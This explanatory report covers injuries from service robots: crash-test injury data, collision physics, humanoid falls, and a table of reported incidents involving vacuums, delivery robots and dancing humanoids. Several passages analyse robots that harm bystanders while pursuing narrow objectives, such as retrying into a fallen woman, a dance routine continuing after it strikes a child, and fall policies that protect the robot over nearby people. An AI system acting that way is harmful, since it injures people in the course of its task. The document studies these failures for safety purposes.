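A robot also needs time to estimate how unpredictable a person is, and it has had no time to observe a child who has just run out from behind a shelf. When Pohland and colleagues moved their software to a real robot, the robot kept a larger distance from people who stood still or stopped unexpectedly. They did not test it with people who zigzagged, because its image processing was too slow and its camera's view was too narrow.

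## Injuries when a robot hits a child or an adult

A robot that can't stop in time may bruise a child or break her ribs. How badly she is hurt depends mostly on the speed of the collision, which part of her body the robot hits and how she lands. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) measured these effects by driving a robot into dummies at a car-testing centre in Switzerland.

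### The crash tests

The robot was Qolo, a mobility device for people who have lost the use of their legs. It weighed 60 kg without a rider, about as much as some delivery and cleaning robots, and 133 kg with an adult dummy strapped in, about as much as an occupied electric wheelchair. A rail system drove it across a concrete floor at a constant speed, and a nylon plate on its front struck the bystander dummy.

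The child dummy represented a child aged three to five, weighed 15 kg and was just over a metre tall. It was hit 14 times, on the head, chest or lower legs. The adult dummy represented an average American man and weighed 81.5 kg. It was hit five times on the lower legs, where a robot's bumper is most likely to hit an adult.

The main test speeds were 1.0, 1.5 and 3.1 metres per second. Because the dummies stood still, these are closing speeds, the speeds at which the robot and the person approach each other. A child running at 1.5 metres per second into a robot moving towards them at 1.6 would produce the highest of the three. The scrubber with the outdated braking zone came close to that when it collided with the running child at a combined 2.9 metres per second.

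### From a blow to a risk of injury

Car-safety engineers rate blows to the head with the head injury criterion (HIC), which combines how sharply the head accelerates with how long this lasts. For any stretch of up to 15 milliseconds, they calculate

Δ*t* × *a*^2.5,

where Δ*t* is the length of the stretch in seconds and *a* is the head's average acceleration in multiples of gravity (g). The HIC is the highest value that any such stretch gives. A steady 60 g scores 28 if it lasts 1 millisecond and 279 if it lasts 10. Doubling the acceleration multiplies the score by 5.7.

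The Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) grades injuries by severity. Level 1 is minor, level 2 is moderate and level 3 is serious, so AIS3+ means a serious injury or worse. Researchers use statistical curves to convert a dummy's measurements into a probability of reaching a given level. These curves are based mostly on adult data, which Paez-Granados and Billard scaled to the child dummy. They note that car-safety ratings treat a 5% risk of AIS3+ as good and 20% as the upper limit.

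### Direct hits

The table gives the estimated risk from the impact with the robot alone, before the dummy reached the floor.

| Impact | Injury | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 3.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's head, 133 kg device | Serious (AIS3+) | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.0% |
| Child's chest, 133 kg device | Serious (AIS3+) | 0.5% | 1.6% | 50.8% |
| Child's chest, 60 kg robot | Serious (AIS3+) | 0.4% | 1.1% | 32.4% |
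| Adult's shin, 133 kg device | Fracture (AIS2+) | 7.7% | 14.9% | 33.2% |

The child's head injury criterion (HIC), a measure of injury risk, rises from 44 at 1.5 metres per second to 549 at 3.1, about twelve times as high for roughly double the speed. The standard navigation reward penalises every collision equally, so it provides no incentive for a robot to slow down before a collision it can't avoid.

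The 14% figure for the head is imprecise. The formula in the Paez-Granados and Billard supplement gives about 31% for the same score, so the published figure must come from another curve. Paez-Granados and Billard also cite a European reference value that equates a HIC of 500 with a 5% risk. The car-safety programme Euro NCAP mentions 700 as an example of a normally accepted limit for its larger child dummies, which represent children aged about six and ten. By all of these measures, a score of 549 is near the limit for children in car safety, but the estimates of how many children would be seriously hurt differ.

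The chest figures are also uncertain. The abstract gives only the higher one, as 50%, although the 60 kg robot is closer to the machines most bystanders meet. When the researchers repeated the test with the heavier robot at 3.2 metres per second, the risk was 40.3%, lower than at 3.1, so ordinary variation between runs could explain much of the gap between the two weights.

The estimated risk depends even more on how chest compression is converted to a probability of injury. The heavier device pushed the child's chest in by 27.6 millimetres. In reference values from seat-belt tests, a 20% risk of serious injury corresponds to 33 millimetres, so the child's risk would be below 20%. Paez-Granados and Billard used a stricter conversion based on airbags.

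The abstract also reports a 20% risk of serious neck injury to the child. The supplement links a 20% risk to a neck tension of 1.55 kilonewtons. The tension peaked slightly below that, at about 1.4 kilonewtons, in the head impact at 3.1 metres per second, but reached 1.63 kilonewtons in a chest impact.

The 33% for the adult's shin is the risk of a fracture classed as moderate, so it isn't directly comparable with the child's figures. Three runs at that speed gave 33.0%, 33.2% and 22.1%. A different measure, based only on compression along the bone, gave a risk below 7% even for a woman over 70. The child dummy had no sensors in its legs. The robot's sensor recorded up to 2.19 kilonewtons in impacts with them, but no accepted method converts that force into a child's fracture risk.

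### Falling after the impact

Hitting the floor was often worse for the dummies than hitting the robot. All 14 impacts knocked the child dummy over, and its head usually struck the concrete:

| Speed of the robot's impact | Falls | HIC on the floor | Risk of serious head injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 4 | 971–1,532 | 38–62% |
| 1.5 m/s | 4 | 404–1,718 | 7–68% |
| 3.0–3.2 m/s | 6 | 44–6,668 | 0.3–99% |

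The gentlest blow to the head scored 9.6, but the fall that followed scored 1,321. A slow robot can cause a dangerous fall because gravity supplies most of the speed. The robot struck the child's head 0.84 metres above the floor, and an object dropped from that height lands at about 4 metres per second, faster than any of the robot's impacts.

How a dummy fell mattered more than the robot's speed. The three worst falls followed fast blows to the chest, which threw the child dummy forward. A fast blow to the legs folded it over the robot, which slowed its fall, and the score for its head hitting the floor was only 44. The adult dummy fell in only three runs because its release mechanism failed in two others. Its head scores were 248 when the robot hit it at 1.0 metres per second, 3,065 at 1.5 and 101 at 3.1.

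These are worst cases, since a dummy doesn't step back or put out its hands. Toddlers fall often and seldom fracture their skulls. But an unsteady 80-year-old may not catch herself either, and she could hit her head on the floor if she stumbles while dodging a robot, even if it never touches her.

### Speed, weight and covering

Paez-Granados and Billard built a model of a robot hitting a head so they could estimate the risk from robots they had not tested. The model treats the robot and the head as round masses with a stiff, damped spring between them. They fitted it to the three head impacts on the child dummy.

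Speed had the largest effect, while the robot's weight made little difference above 20 kg. The reason is that the force depends on both masses together. If the robot weighs *m*ᵣ and the head *m*ₕ, the collision behaves as if a single object had the mass

*m*ᵣ*m*ₕ/(*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ).

For a child's head of 2.7 kg, the reduced mass is 1.4 kg with a 3 kg robot vacuum, 2.4 kg with a 20 kg robot and just under 2.7 kg with a 200 kg scrubber. Once the robot is much heavier than the head, extra weight barely increases the peak acceleration. In the model, a 20 kg robot produces 94% of the peak acceleration that a 200 kg robot does.

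This applies only if the head is free to move away. *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices* (Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont, 2022) reviews research on robot collisions and distinguishes free impacts from clamping, where the person is stuck between the robot and something else. Harm from clamping also depends on the force of the motors and on how long the robot takes to stop. Cleaning robots can create gaps where a person could be clamped. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a sweeper in a German railway underpass that turns on the spot and leaves only a 60-centimetre passage between itself and the wall.

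Designers can also change the robot's covering. Compared with nylon, carbon fibre raised the modelled injury level by 15%, and a softer plastic lowered it by 29%. Rubber reduced peak head acceleration by up to 82% and the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) by up to 93%.

Paez-Granados and Billard tested only nylon, and their model describes solid bodies, not a thin skin over a metal frame. The child's head experienced 194 g at 3.1 metres per second. To reduce that by 82%, the surface has to give way by at least 1.4 centimetres, and a few millimetres of rubber would be fully compressed before reaching that distance. Padding on the robot also doesn't protect the child's head from the impact with the floor.

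### Concussion at 0.15 metres per second

One of the model's predictions seems to contradict the crash tests. According to the paper's main text, a robot moving at only 0.15 metres per second would give a small child a concussion if it hit the child's head. Yet in the tests, the dummy's head had an injury score of almost zero when the robot hit it at 1.0 metres per second.

The supplement resolves most of this. The 0.15 metres per second is the robot's own speed, in a scenario where the child is moving towards it at 1.5 metres per second. They collide at 1.65 metres per second, which is faster than in the two gentler crash tests.

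The model also uses the head's peak acceleration, not the HIC, to predict concussion, with a threshold of about 62 g. In the test at 1.5 metres per second, the dummy's head peaked at 61.6 g, almost exactly the threshold, but the HIC was only 44 because the peak was brief. The test results are therefore consistent with the model, and a low HIC doesn't rule out a concussion.

The concussion threshold comes from research on young people and has a margin of 29 g either way, so some children might suffer a concussion at 33 g. The dummy's head reached 30 g at 1.0 metres per second.

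A child who runs into a nearly stationary robot faces much the same risk of injury as one who runs into a pillar. Slowing the robot from 0.15 metres per second to zero would hardly help her, but a soft surface at the height of her head would.

Another speed in the paper has the same ambiguity, with larger consequences. The main text gives 1.41 metres per second as the relative speed at which a child's risk of skull fracture reaches 5%. In the supplement, this is again the robot's own speed, and the closing speed is about 3.0. The higher figure fits the crash tests much better, because the dummy's risk of skull fracture was above 5% at 3.1 metres per second and far below 5% at 1.5.

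The abstract recommends a closing speed below 1.5 metres per second. If a child runs towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, the robot can meet that limit only by stopping or backing away. A supplier who reads 1.41 metres per second as a limit on the robot's own speed could let it drive at a brisk walking pace. Both limits keep the modelled risk of a skull fracture at or below roughly 5%, but the looser one gives little protection against concussion, and neither accounts for injuries from falling after the collision.

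### What dummies and force sensors miss

The two test dummies can't represent everyone in a supermarket. Paez-Granados and Billard could not obtain a suitable female dummy, and they had none for an elderly person or a crawling baby. They also had no way to measure damage to a child's internal organs, or brain injury from a sudden twist of the head, which the HIC does not account for.

The HIC and the AIS can also miss minor injuries, giving a score of zero to a collision that splits a lip or traps a finger. Both were designed to prevent deaths and severe injuries on the road. Zimmermann and colleagues cite earlier work which found that they are often poorly suited to collisions with workplace robots because the harm is usually milder.

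Engineers test milder contact with a device that imitates one part of the body. A layer of rubber or foam stands in for soft tissue, a spring behind it compresses about as much as that body part would, and a sensor records the force. Film on the surface can show whether a narrow edge concentrates the pressure. Zimmermann and colleagues compared three such devices and found that the peak forces they measured differed by 5% on average. The acceptable limits come from experiments on adult volunteers, many of which studied the onset of pain.

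Memmesheimer and colleagues used four of these devices to test a waist-high robot that collects litter in parks. They drove the robot into the devices at 0.3 metres per second, its target speed when it works autonomously. When an operator steered it remotely and set the speed in place of the planner, the robot went faster and exceeded the acceptable impact force.

The robot had a camera that could usually detect obstacles, but only its bumper was part of a safety function. A bumper reacts after contact has begun, so the robot's speed at first contact matters a great deal. The researchers report that existing test objects imitate adult legs but not children, so they had to make their own shapes of a standing and a squatting five-year-old to test the camera.

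### When a humanoid falls

If a two-legged robot fails, it can injure a toddler or an older person by toppling or slumping and trapping them underneath. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports that current humanoids average 163 cm in height and 66 kg in weight, and that all but two makers cover them in metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic.

By a rough calculation, a 66 kg humanoid releases about 450 joules if its centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres as it falls. The 60 kg robot in the crash tests carried about 290 joules at 3.1 metres per second. Being trapped under a robot gets worse with every extra kilogram, unlike a blow to a free-moving head, and the humanoid weighs more than four times as much as the child dummy.

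An emergency stop can also make a walking robot more dangerous, because the robot needs its motors to stay upright. Cutting the power to a floor scrubber's wheels, by contrast, makes it safer. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used power loss as one way to make their robot fall.

Researchers covered a 42 kg humanoid robot with pads that are soft to the touch and stiffen on impact. When they pushed the robot over, the pads lowered the peak pressure on the floor from 122.8 to 71.6 megapascals. When its arm struck a punching bag, the pads lowered the peak pressure from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals. In a separate test of the material, a 12 mm thick pad cut the peak force of a falling 5 kg weight by 87%.

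The padding results are promising, though some of the researchers work for the robot's maker. They did not drop the robot onto a crash-test dummy, and the pressure on concrete or a punching bag can't be converted into a risk of injury to a child.

How often humanoids fall on people is also unclear. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events between people and humanoids into twelve types. The most common were falls onto a person (18 events), followed by blows from an arm or the torso (15). These counts don't give a rate per hour of use or show how badly anyone was hurt.

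Some researchers train humanoids to fall more gently, but with a narrow objective. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures the forces on the robot's body, the energy of its moving parts and the strain on its joints. *SafeFall* (2025) counts, among other things, how often the robot's head and hands hit something. In more than 5,000 simulated falls, its software greatly reduced damage to the robot, which learned to turn and stretch out an arm to protect its head. That arm may hit a child standing beside the robot, and the fall could still score well on a measure of damage to the robot.

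## Recorded incidents and their causes

Records of accidents involving service robots come mostly from newspapers, company statements and lawsuits, and few establish why the accident happened. A practical way to assign a cause is to work out which change would have prevented the accident: a better objective, better detection, a shorter braking distance, or closer control over scripted or remotely steered motion.

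The table lists twelve reported accidents. The entries in its last column are judgements based on incomplete reports, and some could change if the robots' logs were published.

| Place and date | Robot | Reported harm | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changwon, South Korea, January 2015 | Home vacuum | Hair caught, about ten strands lost | Person not detected |
| Palo Alto, California, July 2016 | Security robot | Toddler's foot swollen, leg scraped | Disputed: not detected, or stopped too late |
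| Arizona, lawsuit reported July 2026 | Delivery robot | Woman allegedly knocked down and rammed | Unclear |
| New Jersey, reported July 2026 | Delivery robot | Cyclist's shoulder broken, head injured | Unknown |
| Chicago, March 2026 (two accidents) | Delivery robots | Bus shelters broken, nobody hurt | Probably glass not detected |
| Tallinn, October 2026 | Delivery robot | Up to nine bus passengers hurt | Traffic light misread |
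| Xiangyang, China, November 2025 | Humanoid | Girl's lip split, four milk teeth lost | Kick under remote control |
| Chengdu, China, February 2026 | Humanoid | Older spectator bruised | Unknown |
| Shaanxi, China, March 2026 | Humanoid | Boy hit in the face | Scripted dance |
| Linyi, China, March 2026 | Humanoid | Boy hit by a leg | Scripted routine |
| Urumqi, China, June 2026 | Humanoid | Boy kicked in the abdomen | Probably scripted routine |

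### The vacuum that caught a sleeping woman's hair

On 3 January 2015 a 52-year-old woman in Changwon was asleep on her floor when a robot vacuum caught her hair. The pain woke her, and she called the emergency services because she couldn't free herself. Two paramedics got her hair out of the nozzle, according to TimesLIVE's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015). WTOP (2015) reported that she lost about ten strands and had no serious injury.

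*South Korean woman's hair 'eaten' by robot vacuum cleaner*, in The Irish Times, reports that the woman had bought the vacuum herself. She was therefore a user rather than a bystander, though the vacuum would presumably have sucked up a visitor's hair too.

Saisubramanian and colleagues wrote that a robot vacuum mistook a woman's hair for dust, but a simple robot vacuum sucks up whatever is under it without classifying anything.

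The vacuum had a second fault, unrelated to recognising people. *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum* (Crowe, 2015) reports that it ran for more than a minute after catching the woman's hair. A motor that cuts out as soon as anything jams it would have shortened the ordeal.

Crowe's article identified the robot as a Roomba. iRobot, which makes the Roomba, then told the publication that the vacuum wasn't one of its models, and Crowe added this at the top of the article. Saisubramanian and colleagues still call it a Roomba. The error matters a little because anyone looking for the cause of the incident would examine the wrong machine's sensors.

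No commercial floor scrubbers appear in the table, although they are far heavier than vacuums and many operate among shoppers. Their absence is weak evidence of safety, because a shopper with a bruised ankle would probably complain to the store manager, and the complaint might go to an insurer without reaching a newspaper.

### The security robot and the toddler

The Knightscope K5 is a security robot that is 1.5 metres tall and weighs about 136 kg. On 7 July 2016, one was patrolling the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto when it and a 16-month-old boy, Harwin Cheng, collided.

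The mother of a toddler at a California mall said that a 300-pound security robot hit his head, that he fell face down and that the robot "did not stop and it kept moving forward". *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Farber, 2016) adds that the robot ran over his right foot, which swelled but did not break.

Knightscope gave a different account, printed in full in *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Crowe, 2016). According to the company, the boy left his guardians and ran towards the robot. It veered left to avoid him, but he ran backwards into the front of it. The robot stopped, he fell, and it resumed its patrol once his guardians had picked him up. The company acknowledged a scrape and a bruise with minor swelling, called the accident "freakish" and apologised.

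The two accounts disagree about who ran into whom and whether the robot stopped, and they point to different causes. If the mother is right, the robot probably failed to detect a small child close to its base. If the company is right, the robot detected the boy but reacted too late. Its objective may then have contributed, because it tried to steer around a running toddler and keep going instead of stopping as soon as he came near.

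According to Knightscope's statement, a toddler ran into the robot and fell, but the robot's sensors recorded no vibration and its motors showed none of the resistance they would meet from an obstacle. The company presumably mentioned this to show that the contact was slight. But it also means that the systems that should detect contact missed it, so a robot that relied on them to stop after hitting a child would not have stopped.

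The mother also said that a security guard had told her the same robot had hurt another child days earlier. Neither Crowe nor Farber reports that anyone confirmed this, or that anyone outside the company examined the robot's data. The K5 has a video camera, so a recording might well have settled most of the dispute.

### Delivery robots on pavements

A 73-year-old woman in Arizona is suing Starship Technologies, which runs several thousand delivery robots around the world. She claims that one of the robots pushed her to the ground and rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up (Wilkins, 2026, *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*). Cortright (2026) reported the suit on 17 July 2026 in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*.

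If the allegation is true, fairly ordinary software could have caused the incident. Many robots respond to a blocked path by backing up and trying again, because they would complete few deliveries if they stopped at the first obstacle. If the robot's detector didn't recognise a person on the ground, the robot would treat her as an object in its path. Each retry would hit her again, and an objective that rewards progress would favour retrying.

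The Arizona case is therefore the closest in the table to a robot harming someone by pursuing its task. However, this account is a plaintiff's allegation, and even if a court accepts it, a remote operator trying to free the robot could have caused the same movements.

Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* reports that a man in New Jersey suffered a broken shoulder and a head injury after a delivery robot hit his bicycle. Cortright writes that he plans to sue Uber and an autonomous-vehicle company. These reports don't describe how the collision happened, so they don't establish its cause. Bicycles are difficult for pavement robots in any case, because a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second covers 4 metres in the 0.8 seconds that the example robot described earlier needs to stop from 1 metre per second.

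*AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes a similar accident. It comes from an OECD monitor that uses software to summarise press articles about harm from AI. The summary mentions a cyclist with a head injury and a broken collarbone, without a name or date. But according to the explanation beneath it, the article describes no actual harm and concerns humanoids. A collarbone is part of the shoulder, so this could be the New Jersey accident listed under the wrong city. It isn't in the table because that might count the same man twice.

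Two delivery robots from different companies drove into glass bus shelters in Chicago in March 2026. Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents* reports that a Serve Robotics machine broke a panel in West Town on a Sunday and a Coco Robotics machine broke another in Old Town on the Tuesday. The companies said nobody was hurt, but neither explained the cause in its statement.

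Two unrelated robots broke the same kind of glass panel within three days, probably because laser scanners often miss glass. If so, a different objective wouldn't have helped. Coco says its robots have a top speed of about 5 miles per hour (2.2 metres per second), and a collision at that speed could hurt someone standing behind the glass.

In accidents like these, a person may also have been steering the robot remotely. According to Engadget, Coco used to have human drivers control its robots remotely for the whole trip, and almost every company in the business has since moved to autonomous driving with occasional human help. If an accident is reported only as involving a "delivery robot", readers therefore can't tell whether software or a person was steering.

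### The red light in Tallinn

The best-documented delivery robot accident happened in Tallinn on 26 October 2026, at about six in the evening. According to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026), a robot entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light, and a bus driver braked sharply but still hit it. Standing passengers fell, and the city's transport company said that up to nine people were injured.

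"Up to nine" seems to be the upper end of an estimate. *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*, from Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, reports that the driver asked whether anyone needed an ambulance and nobody did. The bus continued on its route. The transport company later received a health complaint from one passenger. Abroad, the figure became "at least nine" in Wilkins's article and nine, without qualification, in El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*.

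Starship, which developed the robot, explained the error through its head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo. He said that it was dark, a lit billboard stood behind the traffic lights, and the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's position. He added that the lack of vehicles approaching the robot may have influenced its decision to cross. A bus did arrive, so the robot either hadn't detected it or had misjudged how much time it had to cross.

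El Cronista also quotes him as saying that a light sensor hadn't worked properly, but he told ERR that the improvements would be mainly in software. The two statements are consistent if "light sensor" is a loose translation of a term for the software that reads traffic lights. If a physical sensor broke, the robot should arguably have stopped crossing roads by itself.

This was a detection failure in which the robot misread a signal light. The injured people were inside a bus, where the robot's sensors could not have detected them, and the robot never touched them, so a penalty for passing close to pedestrians would not have helped. The objective could still have made a difference, because a robot that is unsure what a light means can wait, losing only time. The crossing therefore also depended on how certain the software had to be before the robot set off.

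Accounts of what happened next differ. *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* (Loštšin, 2026) reported that the robot left before the police arrived, and a board member of the transport company said that it had fled. Aaviksoo told ERR that the robot had contacted Starship's office, where staff moved it to the kerb, and that it stayed there for about ten minutes. He said the situation had looked clear to the company because the bus had left and no police or rescue vehicles had come. The bus had left because no passenger had asked for an ambulance. Each side seems to have thought it could leave because the situation was calm, and both had gone by the time a passenger's back began to hurt an hour later.

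A robot and a bus had collided in Tallinn before. Rus.Postimees' *Невозможное возможно?* reports that on 22 April 2020 a delivery robot waited on the pavement while a bus turned right, then set off and drove into the bus's right wheel when a third of the bus had passed the corner. Nobody was hurt. The driver said that the robot company's representative insisted such a thing couldn't happen, until he watched the video. If the driver's account is accurate, this was a more basic failure than misreading a traffic light at night.

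### Humanoids that go on dancing

On 21 March 2026, a humanoid robot dancing for a crowd in Shaanxi, China, swung its arm into a boy's face. NDTV's *Dancing Robot Slaps Child In Face At Public Show In China* (2026) says the robot was believed to be a G1, a 35 kg model from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. Handlers rushed to pull it away, but it kept dancing. *宇樹機器人在陝西表演暴走 搧男童一巴掌後繼續跳舞*, from the American Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, reports that the robot danced for more than ten seconds before staff shut it down.

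The robot's persistence fits the way engineers commonly produce such dances. They record a person performing the movement and convert the recording to the robot's proportions. They then train a controller, the software that drives the joints, to copy it in simulation. Many times a second, the simulation scores how closely the robot's joint angles, speeds and posture match the recording at that moment. It may deduct points for jerky movements or falls, but the score does not take spectators into account.

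An invented example shows what such a score favours. Suppose that each step earns

exp(−10*e*²),

where *e* is the average error in the joint angles in radians, and the robot takes 50 steps a second. A perfect copy earns 1 point per step. During a kick the robot's leg strikes a child, which raises the error to 0.3 radians for a tenth of a second. Those five steps earn 0.41 points each instead of 1, so hitting the child costs about 3 points. Holding the leg back for two seconds, with an error of 1 radian, costs almost 100.

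During a show, the controller applies behavior it learned in a simulation without children, rather than comparing these options. Its inputs are typically the recording and the robot's own joint angles, speeds and tilt, so penalizing it in training for hitting people would achieve nothing unless the engineers also added people to the simulation and gave the controller a measurement of where they are.

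Training can even teach a robot to keep moving after a collision. Engineers often push the simulated robot at random so that the controller learns to recover its balance and resume the movement. The controller may then respond to contact with a child, or to a handler's grip, as it would to one of those pushes. This fits what happened in Shaanxi, but reporters didn't identify the software, and an older kind of controller that replays joint positions would also have kept the robot moving.

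Scripted motion and a narrow objective overlap in this incident. No planner was comparing options when the arm swung, but if engineers trained the controller this way, they wrote an objective that covered the dance and omitted the audience.

Accounts of the Shaanxi accident conflict on basic facts. NDTV says the robot was inside a cordoned-off area, while World Journal says the stage had no guard rail. Tape on the floor would fit both descriptions. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times, in *又出包！中國機器人表演到一半 突甩男童一巴掌還繼續跳* (2026), places the show in the street. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* places it in a shopping mall and blames an "AI malfunction", though there was no malfunction if the robot played its routine exactly as recorded.

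In Linyi, Shandong province, staff had taken more precautions. *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (胡, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a show that March with four humanoid robots on a mall stage. The staff put up a cordon and repeatedly told people to keep back, but children climbed over it to touch the robots. During a martial-arts sequence, one robot's leg hit a boy. The rental company said that once a robot has received its command, nobody can stop the performance in time.

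That last point may reflect a real limit of legged machines, which can fall over if an operator cuts the power mid-kick. A controller could learn to lower the robot's leg and stand still on command, but someone would have to include stopping in its training. The rental company also has an interest in blaming the machine rather than its own staff.

An apparently similar accident happened in Urumqi, Xinjiang, on 1 June 2026, when a humanoid robot performing at an amusement park in the city's botanical garden kicked a boy in the abdomen. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) reports that he wasn't seriously hurt and that his mother complained that staff reacted slowly. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, an entry in a public collection of press reports, says that there were no clear barriers and that nobody had established the exact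 cause. It lists motion control and remote operation among the systems that may have been involved.

NDTV also describes a robot at a school sports day in Xinjiang about a month earlier. It tripped and fell seconds into its performance, then began throwing kung-fu kicks while the performers around it backed away. NDTV says the number of people had confused it. A robot whose controller kept following its routine after a fall would behave in much the same way, even if it detected nobody.

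The February accident in Chengdu is a less clear case. According to *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026), a report in China News Weekly (中国新闻周刊), a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path, moved towards the crowd, and knocked down and bruised an older person in the front row. The report adds that the venue had no physical barrier. World Journal says that the robot kicked the spectator and then fell over. The robot may have drifted or, just as plausibly, an operator may have made an error. Drift can occur even when a controller copies every pose well, because each slightly misplaced step shifts the robot's position on the floor.

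Robots can harm bystanders without touching them. NDTV's report on Shaanxi mentions a Unitree robot in Macau that frightened an older woman so badly that she needed hospital treatment. None of the injury measures used in crash tests would cover this kind of harm.

### The kick in Xiangyang

The most serious of the humanoid accidents happened on 12 November 2025, while a kindergarten class was visiting the science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province. It came to wide attention in August 2026. City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* (2026) reports that a robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face and split her upper lip, which needed three stitches. Two of her front teeth came out or came loose at once. She lost two more milk teeth over the following months, according to a later report in World Journal (世界新聞網), *女童看表演遭宇樹機器人踢斷牙、臉留疤 談了9個月終和解* (2026).

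*5岁女童被机器人踢掉4颗牙、面部缝3针，家属索赔15万元* (第一财经 [Yicai], 2026) reports that a robot kicked out four of a five-year-old girl's teeth and that she needed three stitches in her face. Her mother, who watched the museum's security footage several times, told Yicai that the children were standing around the robot. It approached under a staff member's control, took two steps forward, raised its leg and turned. The girl stood still, and the robot's foot struck the left side of her upper lip.

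The museum acknowledged to reporters that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and misoperated the robot. The likely cause is clearer here than in any of the other shows. The operator steered the robot up to a group of small children, and it then kicked. The kick was probably a stored movement that the operator triggered, since working each joint of a kicking leg by hand would be very difficult. The operator chose the robot's position, its controller produced the force of the kick, and neither the controls nor the software checked whether a child was in the way.

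Local officials told journalists that the robot was rehearsing for a show not yet open to the public, according to Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报, *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应*, 2026). The mother says the class visited to watch robots perform. Both can be true, and if so, the museum let a kindergarten class stand close to a robot that was still rehearsing. China News Weekly adds that the operator was still in training, and that the family asked several times for proof of qualifications and training but never received any.

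The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* attributes the same accident to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior", which the museum's explanation contradicts. Anyone who used such summaries to sort accidents by cause would misclassify this operator's mistake as an accident caused by robot autonomy.

The people who put on these shows also have a narrow objective. Zhou Di, an engineer whom Hu interviewed for Yicai, says that many organisers want an impressive performance, so they don't reduce the force or range of the robots' movements. He also says that operators may not know how to use the emergency stop, or may have put it somewhere inconvenient. A former robot renter told Hu that a quick learner can master the controls in an hour or two. That is long enough to learn how to trigger a kick, but probably not to learn to judge how far it reaches.

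### How good the record is

These cases show that service robots hurt people in several ways, but we can't tell from them how often this happens or which kind of robot is the most dangerous.

Independent findings are rare. Tallinn is the case with the most published detail, but its entry in the Machine Record, a register of robot accidents, relies only on press reports and links to no regulator or court document (*A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*). A lawyer told Hu that Chinese traffic police issue a formal finding after a road accident, but that robot accidents usually have no trusted third party to issue one. The recorded explanation therefore tends to come from someone who may have to pay. When the parties settle, as they did in Xiangyang in late August 2026, there may be no public finding.

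Calculating an accident rate requires a count of accidents and a total of hours or distance, and companies mainly supply the second. Knightscope said in its statement about the toddler that its robots had covered over 25,000 miles in more than 35,000 hours "without any reported incidents", presumably before this one. If the toddler's accident was the only injury in 35,000 hours, the 95% range for the true rate runs from one injury per 6,300 hours to one per 1.4 million. For a robot that patrols 12 hours a day, that is between one injury every year and a half and one every three centuries. If the guard was right about the other child, the best estimate of the rate doubles.

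Coco's figure is even less informative. The company said after the Chicago crash that it was the first time in more than a million miles that one of its robots had hit "a structure like this". The claim covers only structures, so it can't be used to estimate how many people the robots had hit. Some of those miles probably also date from when people steered the robots, which would make them weak evidence about the software.

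Starship has a much longer record. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Lieferroboter baut Unfall mit Bus und fährt weiter* (2026), Aaviksoo said its robots had made 11 million deliveries, travelled 24 million kilometres and successfully crossed the Tallinn junction more than 4,000 times. He called such accidents rare but did not give the number of injuries over that distance.

At one failure in 4,000 crossings, a fleet of a thousand robots that each crossed ten such junctions a day would fail two or three times daily. The real rate is surely lower, because this junction came to attention only after a robot had failed there, and most crossings are easier. But some of the earlier crossings described as successful may also have included errors. A robot that crosses on red when no traffic is coming reaches the other side without harm, and the trip looks like a success unless somebody checks the light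 in the recording.

Official statistics don't yet provide the missing data. After the bus accident, Maria Pashkevich of Estonia's Transport Administration told ERR that the agency's database contained no injuries in accidents involving delivery robots. She added that some may have occurred without being reported to the police. Insurers lack the data too. The lawyer in Hu's article says that China has almost no history of claims for intelligent robots.

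Newspapers choose stories for reasons other than the severity of the injury. The incident in Changwon, in which a person on the floor lost about ten strands of hair, made the news in Washington, Ireland and South Africa. The AI Incident Database lists 27 reports on the toddler in Palo Alto, who was bruised by a mall security robot, a novelty in 2016. It lists only five on the boy in Urumqi, who was kicked in the stomach in a way that looked deliberate. The girl in Xiangyang had far worse injuries than either boy, but her case drew wide attention only nine months later, during a dispute over compensation.

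Dancing humanoids may be overrepresented among recorded incidents simply because they perform in front of people filming on their phones. A delivery robot that knocks over a patient in a hospital corridor at night has no such audience. The former renter told Hu that colleagues had bumped into children while operating robots at shows, but gave no sign that any of those collisions had made the news.

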